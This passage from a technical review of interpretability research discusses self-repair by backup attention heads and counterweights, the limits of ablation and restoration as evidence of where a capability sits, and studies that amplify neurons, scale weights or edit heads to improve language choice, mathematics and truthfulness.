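Gong and colleagues tested the method on the names task, with the three name movers as S. They ranked the other 141 heads and measured how high the eight known backups placed using ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. Random ranking would give 0.5.

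| Ranking method | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based method in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablating each head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The result depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues took 5,000 random sets of three heads and picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. Removing those sets instead of the name movers gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.40. The method also worked with mean ablation (0.974), so spoofing by zeros is unlikely to explain the result.

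However, ROC-AUC makes the ranking look more precise than it is, because only eight of the 141 heads are backups. Of the top eight heads in the ranking, four were known backups. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers, without removing anything, did almost as well, with an ROC-AUC of 0.93. This was possible because GPT-2's backups aren't fully dormant. They already contribute 0.57 to the margin in the intact model, so they don't reach the extreme that the proof describes.

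Even so, the repair does come from the backups. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight known backups at their normal outputs so they could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57.

They then added the method's top eight heads to a circuit that lacked backups. They defined its incompleteness as

| (fall in the model's margin) − (fall in the circuit's margin) |

when both lose the name movers. Adding the heads lowered this from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads left it at about 0.50. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal did even better on this measure, at 0.18. But knocking out that second group of heads had a much less similar effect to knocking out the known backups. A circuit can therefore respond to damage much as the whole model does and still contain the wrong parts.

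The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. A component's score correlated positively with the repair it carried in 11 of 12 held-out tests, which covered four kinds of mechanism, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The heads that the method chose completed a circuit better than random heads did in all eight other models, but better than other heads of the same type in only five.

### Ablation as a dose

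Ahmad and colleagues doubt that backups switch on. They argue that apparent compensation comes from an opposing influence already present in the intact model.

They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the asserted fact and had the opposite answer. Let a be a component's activation on one statement and a′ its activation on the partner. With the midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast Δ = a′ − a, setting the activation to v amounts to a dose of

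λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the activation as it was. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, which removes the difference between true and false. A dose of −1 replaces it with the partner's value.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 3. Zeroing the neuron gives a dose of 2 × 3 / (−2) = −3 on the true statement and +3 on the false one. Both doses produce three times the signal for "false". A researcher who meant to delete the signal has therefore reversed it on the true statement and tripled it on the false one.

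Mean ablation gives doses near 0 on average, but the dose for a single pair can be large if the contrast is small. For example, if the activation is 3.1 on the true statement and 2.9 on the false one, and the dataset average is 3.2, mean ablation on the true statement gives a dose of 2, which doubles the signal.

In each model, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the verdict. They changed the dose on these neurons and measured how much other directions later in the model contributed to the verdict. For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

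E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the direction contributes at dose 0, and the slope γ is its response to the main neurons. Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Sixteen of these were relays, whose positive slope means they passed on the main neurons' signal. The other 52 were counterweights, which had a negative slope.

A hypothetical counterweight direction with own = 0 and γ = −2 contributes −2 in the intact model, where the dose is 1, and so opposes the verdict. When an ablation reduces the dose to 0, the direction contributes 0. This increase of 2 looks like compensation, but the direction still responds to its input by the same rule.

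A component that switched on only after a loss would have a flat response followed by a rise. To check for this, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the contribution at ½ and −½. The median error was 9% of the direction's range. This is evidence against a sudden switch, though they acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit as well.

### Recruited backups or standing opposition

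Gong and colleagues describe backups that the removal of the main heads recruits, whereas Ahmad and colleagues describe a fixed response that the removal merely exposes. Their measurements conflict less than their descriptions. In the names task, the backups' contribution grew steadily as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers, which fits a slope at least as well as a switch. Their contribution also rose from 0.57 to 1.68 as the name movers' signal disappeared. That would be a negative slope, so the backups would probably count as counterweights even though they favored the right name from the start. (The translation is rough, because Gong and colleagues measured direct contributions and Ahmad and colleagues measured total ones.)

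Conditional co-ablation can't distinguish between the two accounts because it compares only two states, and a line can pass through any two points. The dose experiments are better suited to the question, but their scope is narrow. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task at one answer position, and they chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. In GPT-2 small's names circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. These results are good evidence that much apparent repair is a standing response, but much weaker evidence for their broader claim that self-repair has a single explanation.

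It matters for localization which account is right. If a true backup takes over, the model has two components that can do the job. If instead a component that was working against the answer does so less, the answer may survive without a second component that can produce it.

### Sufficiency without necessity

When either of two components can support a capability alone, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. Bair and colleagues reported the opposite for their mathematics heads, which were necessary but not sufficient. Two studies from November 2026 illustrate that a component's sufficiency is little evidence that it is necessary.

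In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), researchers trained small blocks of input vectors, each of which makes an otherwise unchanged language model perform one operation, such as shifting a string of digits to the left or swapping adjacent digits. Most blocks worked almost perfectly alone. With two blocks in the same prompt, average accuracy on the combined task was at most 7.6%, but applying them in two separate calls gave at least 88.2%.

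To find out why, the researchers took internal states from runs that worked and pasted them into runs that failed. This raised accuracy by at least 10 points in 19 of 30 cases. They also mean-ablated selected internal readouts to test whether the model needed them, which changed the result in none of 32 cases. *When Skills Fail to Compose* rightly concludes that restoring a behavior doesn't identify the pathway through which it normally fails. As with the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" circuit, a transplanted state may carry a result that the failing run never computed, regardless of where the original fault was.

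Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, studied models that process images and text. They estimated how each internal state affects the model's final state, averaged the estimates over many examples, and used the averages to find directions that correspond to concepts such as "bicycle". Changing these concepts inside the model redirected its answers, including answers to questions that require multi-step reasoning.

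An orderly change of answer is more informative than a collapse, as with the wrong capitals that Deng and colleagues obtained. If a researcher replaces "bicycle" with "car" inside the model and the model then says that the vehicle has four wheels, it must have used the new concept in its later reasoning. But the model might still be able to count a bicycle's wheels without the "bicycle" direction, by using other information from the image. Huang and Wang also found that the effects generally grew when they used more directions for each concept, so the direction for a concept's name alone seems to have captured only part of what the model uses.

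### Why passing both tests does not single out a mechanism

Suppose corrupting component A breaks a behavior and restoring A brings it back. We would expect this if A performs the computation alone, but also if an earlier component D performs it and A only passes on the result. In the second case, corrupting A blocks the result and restoring A supplies it.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call a group of hypotheses that the available tests can't tell apart an equivalence class. They combine this idea with a ladder of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For a model that refuses harmful requests, the three rungs would be:

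1. Association: do certain activations occur together with refusals?
2. Intervention: does changing those activations change how often the model refuses?
3. Counterfactual: on a particular prompt that the model answered, would a different activation have made it refuse?

Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. Ablation is on the second rung because it measures how an intervention changes behavior on the prompts tested. The claim that a circuit is a key mediator of a behavior is on the third rung, according to Joshi and colleagues, who describe the evidence from ablating the circuit as "not yet a unique localisation".

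They also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strict for a question about one component on one prompt, since a researcher can rerun that prompt with a different activation and observe the result. McGrath and colleagues similarly note that researchers know a network's causal structure with complete certainty. The more serious problem is that several mechanisms could explain the effect of an intervention, even when a researcher knows exactly what that effect is.

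Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of which is magnetized. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet distinguishes them. Similarly, removing GPT-2's name movers revealed the role of their backups, which had looked unimportant when researchers ablated them one at a time. Corrupting D would likewise distinguish a component that works alone from one that relays D's result. If the behavior broke, researchers could test whether D acts through A by using path patching, which changes a component's output only along chosen routes.

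Each such test rules out some mechanisms and leaves others possible. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers state which interventions they used and which explanations still fit the results. For a component that passes both tests, researchers would report that its activity is necessary and sufficient for the behavior on these prompts, and that it may be computing the answer or relaying it.

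## Why breaking a capability is easier than improving it

Restoring a component in a corrupted run can at most return a model to its normal performance. A more demanding test is to change a component in the intact model and see whether performance rises above normal. Researchers have tried this at several places where ablation does severe damage. Some of them improved the model, but often at something other than what the ablation had destroyed.

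Improvement is harder for a mathematical reason that applies to any trained network.

### Random steps in a million dimensions

Suppose a model has n weights and a certain loss on some task, where a lower loss is better. If a researcher changes the weights by a vector d, the loss changes by about

g·d + ½ dᵀHd

Here g is the gradient, which lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. The first term can be positive or negative. The second is usually positive in a trained model, because training has moved the weights to a low point of the loss, where it mostly curves upward.

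Now let d have length r and a random direction.

1. The first term equals r|g| times the cosine of the angle between d and g. The squared cosines of d with n perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each averages 1/n, and a typical cosine is about 1/√n. The first-order effect is therefore about r|g|/√n, up or down.
2. The Hessian has n perpendicular axes of its own, each with a curvature. A step costs half the curvature times its squared length along that axis, which averages r²/n. Adding up the axes gives an average cost of r² tr(H)/(2n), where tr(H) is the sum of all the curvatures.

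In this invented example, n is a million, |g| is 1 and tr(H) is 10,000. A random step of length 1 changes the loss by about 0.001 through the first-order term and raises it by 0.005 on average through the second-order term. A step of the same length directly against the gradient lowers the loss by about 1 if the curvature in that direction is small.

| Step length | First-order effect | Average second-order cost | Chance that a random step lowers the loss | Gain from a step against the gradient |
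|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±0.00001 | 0.0000005 | 48% | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | ±0.0001 | 0.00005 | 31% | 0.1 |
| 1 | ±0.001 | 0.005 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 |

(The chances assume that many directions share the curvature, so that the cost hardly varies from one random step to the next.)

A very small random change to a model improves it nearly half the time, but by too little to notice. Almost all random changes large enough to have a noticeable effect make the model worse.

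Models learn from a mixture of texts. At a minimum of the loss on the whole mixture, the gradients for mathematics, French and everything else cancel out, though each may be far from zero on its own. A small step can then improve mathematics, but only by making the model worse at something else in the mixture. If training had instead minimized the loss on this task alone, the gradient would be zero and no small step could improve the model.

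Ablation is too large a step for the formula to be exact. It changes a weight by 100% of its value, or overwrites a head's entire output, and the loss doesn't stay quadratic over changes that large. The direction isn't random either, since zeroing a weight always moves it toward zero. But nothing in training would tend to leave an improvement in that direction, so we should still expect most ablations to do harm. The formula explains why ablation usually does damage, but it doesn't predict how much.

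### What an improvement rules out

The rival explanations for a collapse, such as a misleading replacement value or a broken attention sink, give no reason to expect performance to rise when a researcher amplifies the component instead of ablating it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that amplifying the right heads improves mathematics with probability 0.2, and amplifying the wrong ones does so with probability 0.01. An improvement is then strong evidence for localization. Its likelihood ratio is 20, which raises a 10% belief to about 69%, whereas the plain collapse in the first section raised it only to about 15%. A failure to improve is weak evidence against localization, because improvement is difficult even in the right place. Its likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.99, which lowers the 10% belief only to about 8%.

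The size of a collapse doesn't predict whether amplification will help, as a simple model shows. Let s be a factor that multiplies a component's output, so that 0 is zero ablation, 1 is the intact model and 1.1 is a slight amplification. Suppose the loss is c(s − 1)², which means that training found the best value. Ablation then raises the loss by c, and any amplification also raises it. If the best value is instead 1.1, the loss is c(s − 1.1)². Ablation raises it by 1.2c, and amplification to 1.1 lowers it by 0.01c. Ablation does similar damage in both cases, but amplification helps only in the second, where the largest possible gain is less than a hundredth of the damage.

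The value of 0.01 in the example above applies to one change that the researcher chose in advance. Training instead searches for a change that improves performance, and it can often find one in weights with no special connection to the task.

### Training the weights that matter most

Super weights are single weights whose removal ruins an entire model. Because they matter so much, training only these few weights might be an efficient way to improve the model. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) tested this idea on two OLMo models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*.

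They first ablated super weights that Yu and colleagues had located earlier. Zeroing two weights in OLMo-1B raised its perplexity 3,663-fold, from 13 to 47,951, and its accuracy on ARC-Easy's four-option science questions fell from 60.6% to 27.0%, close to guessing. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose 4,400-fold, but its accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Much of its knowledge of science must therefore have survived, even though it could no longer predict ordinary text.

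Next, they froze all but the largest weights and trained those on 2,251 ARC-Easy questions. They compared the results with those from training other parts of the model. One comparison used a low-rank update (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, so training relatively few numbers changes every entry in the matrix.

| Trained part of OLMo-1B | Trainable numbers | ARC-Easy accuracy |
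|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.65% |
| Top-ranked weights | 100 | 25.30% |
| Top-ranked weights | 4,096 | 26.30% |
| Top-ranked weights and their neighbors in the matrix | about 36,900 | 25.59% |
| Random weights in the down-projections | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| Low-rank update of the down-projections | 1.31 million | 68.77% |

The largest weights concentrate in the down-projections, so the random control rules out the explanation that these layers can't learn. It also rules out that 4,096 weights are too few. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that a parameter's importance doesn't imply that training it in isolation is useful.

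However, most of the trained weights were not the ones ablated. The ablation removed two weights, and the smallest training run changed 100. Subramanian and colleagues describe how they selected the weights inconsistently. In their methods section they rank weights by size, but in their limitations they say they used the positions that cause spikes in activation. Most of the weights in the larger sets must have been chosen by size, because only 58 positions ever caused the largest spikes in 1,000 texts. Size is also a poor guide to importance. In five other models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B, zeroing the two largest weights made no measurable difference.

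### Was the training itself a lesion?

A model that merely failed to learn would have stayed at about 61% accuracy. The drop to 25% means training damaged the model, so the experiment may be another case of breaking sensitive weights rather than evidence that they can't be improved.

The size of the changes supports this reading. Subramanian and colleagues used AdamW, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so each step moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate (0.0001 here), however steep the loss is. Three passes through 2,251 questions in batches of 16 take about 420 steps, enough to move a weight by about 0.04. The super weights had an average size of 0.206, and training changed them by 8% on average, or very roughly 0.017. Some changed by as much as 31%.

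Changing a weight alters the layer's output by that change times the activation it multiplies. If the activation at a super weight is 50 times the usual size, the same change has 50 times the effect on the output, and the second-order term in the change in loss is 2,500 times as large. So although the super weights and the random weights had the same learning rate, training may have disturbed the output much more through the super weights. Training the super weights again at a much lower rate would test this. Subramanian and colleagues report no such experiment, although they list uncoordinated changes to isolated outliers as a cause of the failure.

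The mathematical analysis by Subramanian and colleagues doesn't settle the question. If the activation at a super weight is M times the usual size, the gradient there is M times as large and the curvature M² times as large. An optimizer that divides the gradient by the curvature would move the super weight by only 1/M of the usual distance, which would protect it. But they acknowledge that AdamW, which doesn't divide by the curvature, produces updates of similar size everywhere. The protection in their theorem therefore doesn't apply to the optimizer they used, which makes damage more likely.

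They also measured the curvature. Given activations 5 to 10 times the usual size, they expected it to be about 100 times higher at super weights than at random positions. The average ratio was 2.48 and the median was 0.86, so at most of the positions the curvature was lower than at a random one. They attribute the shortfall partly to noise, but many of the positions they tested probably weren't super weights. They had taken the top candidates from every layer, and at least some of these tests used a small Qwen model, from a family in which zeroing the largest weights had done nothing.

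The highest ratio was 74.5, which suggests that a few positions are extremely sensitive while most are ordinary. A few such positions among the 4,096 trained weights could ruin the model. In OLMo-1B, nine positions caused the largest spikes in all 1,000 texts, so researchers could freeze those nine and train the rest. If accuracy then rose, the problem would be a few sensitive weights rather than training important weights in general.

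The gap between 25% and 64% is too large to be due to chance, but the improvement from 60.65% to 64.18% is less certain because it comes from one run on one model. The study's standard low-rank method scored 66.88% in one experiment but averaged 62.90% over ten runs in another, so differences of a few points between its experiments may not mean much.

Even so, a gain from training randomly chosen weights would not be surprising. The 4,096 weights are about three millionths of the model, and Subramanian and colleagues argue that a set this small covers almost none of the directions useful for fine-tuning. But a random set's share of the gradient's length is the square root of its share of the weights, or about 0.18% here. Training also moves those weights in the direction that improves performance, so it gains 64 times (√4,096) the typical first-order effect of a random step of the same length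 through the whole model. An improvement from training should therefore be compared with the improvement from training equally large sets elsewhere before it counts as evidence of location.

### Neurons for particular languages

Other researchers have tried to amplify neurons that ablation had linked to a capability. The longest series of these attempts targeted neurons that are active mainly on text in one language.

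Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, measured how often each neuron's activation was above zero in several languages. They scaled the frequencies to add up to 1 and computed their entropy:

−Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the scaled frequency for language k. The entropy is 0 if a neuron is active in only one language and highest if it is equally active in all. They selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, excluding those that were rarely active. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, this gave about 23,000 neurons.

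Zeroing one language's neurons raised perplexity mainly in that language. To show the effect on writing, GPT-4 graded, on a scale of 1 to 10, the model's answers to open questions. The last column below is the average over the five runs in which another language's neurons were zeroed.

| Language of the question | Intact | Random neurons off | Own neurons off | Another language's neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
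| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.60 |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 3.22 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.70 |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.30 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.49 |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.63 |

Zeroing a language's own neurons lowered its score by 1.39 points on average, while zeroing another language's neurons lowered it by 0.63. The neurons are therefore partly specific to their language, though less so than their name suggests. Zeroing the Spanish neurons lowered the French score by 1.62 and the Spanish score by 1.50, and zeroing the Japanese neurons lowered the Chinese score slightly more than the Japanese score.

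Tang and colleagues then tried to improve the model by raising the neurons' activations to their average in the chosen language. LLaMA-2 often answered questions in the wrong language, usually English, and this intervention largely fixed that. The share of Indonesian questions it answered in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%. The quality of the answers changed much less, with an average gain of 0.16 points, about an eighth of the damage from zeroing, and the Vietnamese score fell. They didn't amplify random neurons for comparison, but switching random neurons off had changed scores by up to 0.26 points in either direction, and only the Spanish gain of 0.51 is clearly larger.

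In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) looked for improved scores on tasks with right answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on a task in English, then tested them in other languages while setting the target language's neurons to fixed values. The table shows exact-match scores for Llama 3.1 on XQuAD, where the model must find the answer to a question in a passage. The neurons were selected using Tang and colleagues' method.

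| | No change | Zero | Average activation | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 41 | 32 | 40 | 31 |
| Hindi | 38 | 23 | 40 | 36 |
| Chinese | 56 | 33 | 10 | 3 |

Zeroing the neurons lowered every score, so the model needed them for this task. Raising their activations didn't reliably help, and in Chinese it did far more harm than zeroing. With neurons chosen by another method, setting the activations to their average raised the Chinese score from 56 to 61 but lowered the Vietnamese and Hindi scores. On the other task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, gains were less than one percentage point.

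Mondal and colleagues suggest that these neurons also serve other functions, which the intervention disrupts. A simpler problem is that a fixed value, however high, carries no information about the input, so the "activated" neurons in this experiment were also ablated. Any benefit from a stronger language signal had to outweigh the loss of that information. Multiplying each activation by 1.2, say, would be a fairer test of amplification because it would preserve the differences between inputs.

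Mondal and colleagues also fine-tuned the language-specific neurons and again found no improvement. On the sentence task, Llama's accuracy in Vietnamese was 80.2% after they trained its English neurons, 80.1% after they trained its Vietnamese neurons, and 80.5% when they trained neither. Training random neurons gave similar results. This comparison is weak evidence that the chosen neurons are no better than random ones, because every version also trained the attention layers, which may have learned the task on their own. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons had lowered accuracy on this task by less than a point, so there was little reason to expect training them to raise it.

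### Choosing a language and using it well

Amplification did better when researchers measured which language a model uses. In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) worked with 18 languages and six models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They fixed each language-specific neuron at a high value taken from text in its language. On factual questions, this shifted the models' preference toward the target-language answer more than 90% of the time.

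Accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tasks hardly changed when Rahmanisa and colleagues amplified the neurons of the language in which they asked the questions. The average change for a model and task ranged from −0.76 to +1.27 percentage points, though some individual languages gained up to 10%. All six models improved on one set of knowledge questions, by about half a point on average, but four got slightly worse on a test of causal reasoning. Amplifying the neurons of a different language lowered average accuracy in nearly every case, by up to 7 points. The researchers compared the neurons with less specific ones, which did worse, but not with random ones.

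Their translation experiment separates the model's choice of output language from its competence in that language. They asked SeaLLMs-v3 7B to translate from English into French, with prompts that either named French or just asked for a translation into "the target language". They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

| | Normal | French neurons amplified |
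|---|---|---|
| Prompt does not name French | 0.3 | 25.0 |
| Prompt names French | 30.5 | 29.1 |

Amplification raised the score 80-fold when the prompt left the language open. But the intact model scored higher still when the prompt named French, and amplification then made it slightly worse. The neurons evidently signaled that the answer should be in French rather than improving the model's ability to translate. A researcher who saw only the top row might have reported the 80-fold increase as an improvement in translation.

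Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result with Neural FOXP2, a more elaborate method that tries to make Hindi or Spanish the default language of LLaMA-3 8B. They trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations, looked for features that were more active in Hindi than in English, and kept those that also made Hindi words more likely when increased. They then found the main directions in which these features differ between matched English and Hindi prompts. While the model runs, the method pushes the features along those directions and subtracts part of the pattern associated with English.

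They measured success by the total probability of Hindi tokens minus that of English tokens at the start of an answer. This difference was −0.55 in the intact model and rose to +0.30 under Neural FOXP2. It was −0.23 when they instead told the model to answer in Hindi, and −0.49 when they edited the same number of randomly chosen features.

The control matches the number of features but perhaps not the size of the push. That size depends on how much the chosen features differ between English and Hindi, and random features presumably differ very little. A control that pushed random features equally far would be more convincing. Still, for the reasons in the derivation above, such a push would probably be much more likely to damage the output than to turn it into Hindi.

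The method improved the model's choice of language. The average change in task scores was −0.01, although Saha and colleagues claim in their abstract that performance improved in translation, question answering and other tasks. They distinguish between a model defaulting to a language and being proficient in it, and say that steering can't supply competence the model lacks.

An intervention can change a model's default language even if interventions rarely improve a capability. Training pushes a model to continue text in whatever language is likely, which for a vague prompt is often English. Training never minimized a loss that rewards Hindi for such prompts, so the gradient of that loss may be very steep. There is much less room to improve a capability that training has already optimized over trillions of tokens.

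### Scaling the weights for mathematics

In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) had the most direct success at improving a capability by changing the same weights whose ablation destroys it. They studied five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They scored every weight in the attention and MLP layers by its absolute size times the overall size of the activation it multiplies, added up over a set of examples. They computed one set of scores on mathematics problems and another on general text tasks. A weight counted as specific to mathematics if it was in the top K% of its layer for mathematics but not for the general task.

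Setting these weights to zero almost eliminated the models' ability to solve school word problems. Scores for reading comprehension and general knowledge fell only about as much as after zeroing random weights. Scores on three other mathematics tests also collapsed, while those on five other tests of language and everyday reasoning mostly held up. This is good evidence that the weights matter specifically for mathematics, but not that the capability has a compact location. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the chosen weights were 1.5% to 1.8% of the total, spread about evenly over all its layers.

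Christ and colleagues then multiplied the math-specific weights by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the largest model. Scores on the word problems rose by 3 to 6 percentage points, a relative gain of 4% to 17%. On a harder set of competition problems, the relative gains were 5% to 35%. Reading comprehension and general knowledge did not get worse. Scaling weights by importance alone, without excluding those that also matter for general tasks, hurt performance or helped only slightly. Scaling random weights helped some models but not others.

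This is a real test of amplification, because multiplying a weight preserves its information. But the gains on the word problems are small for a test of 200 questions, where 3 to 6 points is only 6 to 12 questions. Suppose the original and scaled models differ on 30 questions. If scaling made no difference to ability, each of these would be equally likely to favor either model, and the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of about 5.5 questions. A gain of 6 to 12 is only one or two standard deviations. Christ and colleagues also tried eight values of K and reported the best, which favors lucky results. They repeated each experiment five times, but they varied the examples used to choose the weights, not the test questions.

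The gains on the competition problems also appeared in every model, which makes pure luck less likely. Together, the results are moderate evidence that scaling these weights improves performance in mathematics, but weaker evidence that these weights are special, because random scaling sometimes worked as well.

The scaled weights also differed somewhat from the removed ones. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, removal worked best with K at 15% and scaling with K at 5%. The 5% set isn't entirely contained in the 15% set. A weight in the top 3% for mathematics and the top 10% for general tasks belongs to the 5% set, but the 15% set excludes it because it is also in the top 15% for general tasks. The removal experiment may therefore have left alone some of the weights that improved mathematics when scaled. Scaling exactly the set whose removal destroys mathematics, and reporting every value of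 K, would connect the two results properly.

### Ablations that improve a model

Some ablations raise a model's score, but small increases need no special explanation. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in Llama-3.2-3B, its accuracy on ARC-Easy rose from 74.5% to 74.9%, and they suggest that these weights might do slight harm. But the increase is about 10 of 2,376 questions, and equally harmless ablations in other models changed scores by similar amounts in both directions. Switching off random neurons likewise improved LLaMA-2's answers in three of the six languages that Tang and colleagues graded.

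Nguyen and colleagues improved SmolLM3's arithmetic by 13 points by removing a few heads. This is consistent with the rule that most ablations do harm, because they searched for heads whose removal would help. A model with 500 heads has about 21 million sets of three, so if only one set in a million improved a task, there would still be about 20 to find. The gain also held on unseen problems, so it wasn't just luck in the search.

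An improvement of this kind is unusually clear evidence about location. The ablated heads give the same output for every problem, so whatever SmolLM3 uses to solve the problems after the ablation must be in the rest of the model. The intact model contained it too, but the heads apparently interfered with it.

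## What a successful edit shows about location

The source of an improvement is harder to identify after an edit that adds something than after an ablation, where the improvement must come from the parts that remain. If a researcher trains a vector, adds it to one head's output and sees the model improve, the improvement may come from what the head normally computes or from the vector itself. Many researchers nevertheless treat a successful edit as confirmation that they have located a behavior.

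### Steering truthfulness through 16 heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this reasoning on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. They studied truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

They began by repeating an existing method, inference-time intervention:

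1. They fed the model questions together with true or false answers and recorded each head's output, a vector of 128 numbers.
2. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from this vector whether the answer was true. They selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.
3. At each selected head, they took the difference between the average output for true answers and the average for false ones. While the model wrote its own answers, they added a multiple of this difference to the head's output.

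Language models trained as judges graded the answers for truthfulness and informativeness. Wang and Veitch multiplied the two average scores, so a model couldn't score well by being truthful but evasive.

For comparison, they steered 16 random sets of 16 heads in the same way. Steering the probed heads worked far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering random heads often had no noticeable effect. This is weaker evidence that the probed heads are special than it looks, because the probe and the edit depend on the same data. If a head's output hardly differs between true and false answers, its probe will be inaccurate, and the difference between its averages for the two will be mostly noise. The random heads may therefore have failed because the edit was poor, and a better edit might work there.

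### The best edit at each location

To find out, Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location. They formed 6,560 training pairs, each with a true and a false answer to the same question. For each pair, let

h = log[ P(true) / P₀(true) ] − log[ P(false) / P₀(false) ]

where P₀ is an answer's probability before the edit and P its probability after. Training minimizes (h − 1/(2τ))². If τ is 0.5, the target for h is 1, so the edit should multiply the odds of the true answer over the false one by about 2.7. A fixed target also discourages training from distorting the model just to make h as large as possible.

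In each edited layer, the edit adds this vector to the residual stream:

⟨a, o⟩ · W b

Here o is a single vector that joins the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, and W is the matrix that normally maps those outputs to the residual stream. Training sets the vectors a and b. The vector b determines what the edit writes, and ⟨a, o⟩ determines how strongly it writes for a given input. To confine an edit to certain heads, Wang and Veitch kept the entries of b for all other heads at zero.

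Their benchmark was the same kind of edit with every head available. They describe it as aligning the full model, although it changes only the attention output matrices, each by the simplest possible update. It still achieved a nearly perfect combined score for truthfulness and informativeness, so ordinary fine-tuning could have done little better.

The best edits at the 16 probed heads roughly matched this benchmark, but in many cases so did the best edits at the random heads, where simple steering had failed. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the benchmark, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

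A researcher who had found just one of those five heads would have had only limited evidence of location, even though the edit acts through a thousandth of the model's heads and works as well as an edit to all of them. If a random head passes this test with a probability of 5/24, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 4.8, which would raise a 10% belief to at most 35%. For sets of 16 heads, the ratio is close to 1. The 5/24 rate also undermines any claim that the head is the only such place, since it implies that about 210 of the model's heads would pass, though with a sample of 24 the true number could easily be 70 or 430.

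The label "single head" slightly overstates how local these edits are. They write through one head, but ⟨a, o⟩ reads all 32 heads in the layer, and 4,096 of the 4,224 trained numbers are in a. An edit could therefore use relevant information from neighboring heads. A constant strength would be a stricter test. The heads are not interchangeable, though, since 19 of the 24 fell short.

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, did use constant edits, and the choice of heads mattered more. They trained scaling factors for every head and kept the 3% of heads whose factors became largest. They then trained a fixed vector to add to each of those heads. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA for vectors trained at different sets of heads.

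| | No edit | Random heads | Heads chosen by probing | Heads chosen by scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 31.5% | 55.2% | 56.7% | 60.5% |
| Llama 2-7B | 28.4% | 46.6% | 57.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama 2-13B | 29.1% | 54.3% | 56.5% | 56.7% |

Random heads still gave between 61% and 91% of the best gain. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Wang and Veitch also found that probed heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. Yin and colleagues also chose their heads by training on the task, which finds the places where a small edit works best, not necessarily the places the model normally uses.

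### Causal tracing and the editing of facts

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) had already separated the two for factual knowledge. It examined ROME, a method that changes one MLP block's down-projection so that a model states a new "fact", for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. ROME's developers had chosen which layer to edit by causal tracing, a version of the restoration test. A researcher adds noise to the vectors for the subject ("Autonomous University of Madrid") until the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations at a few adjacent layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns.

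If editing works best where a fact is stored, edits should succeed most at the layers with the largest tracing effects. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

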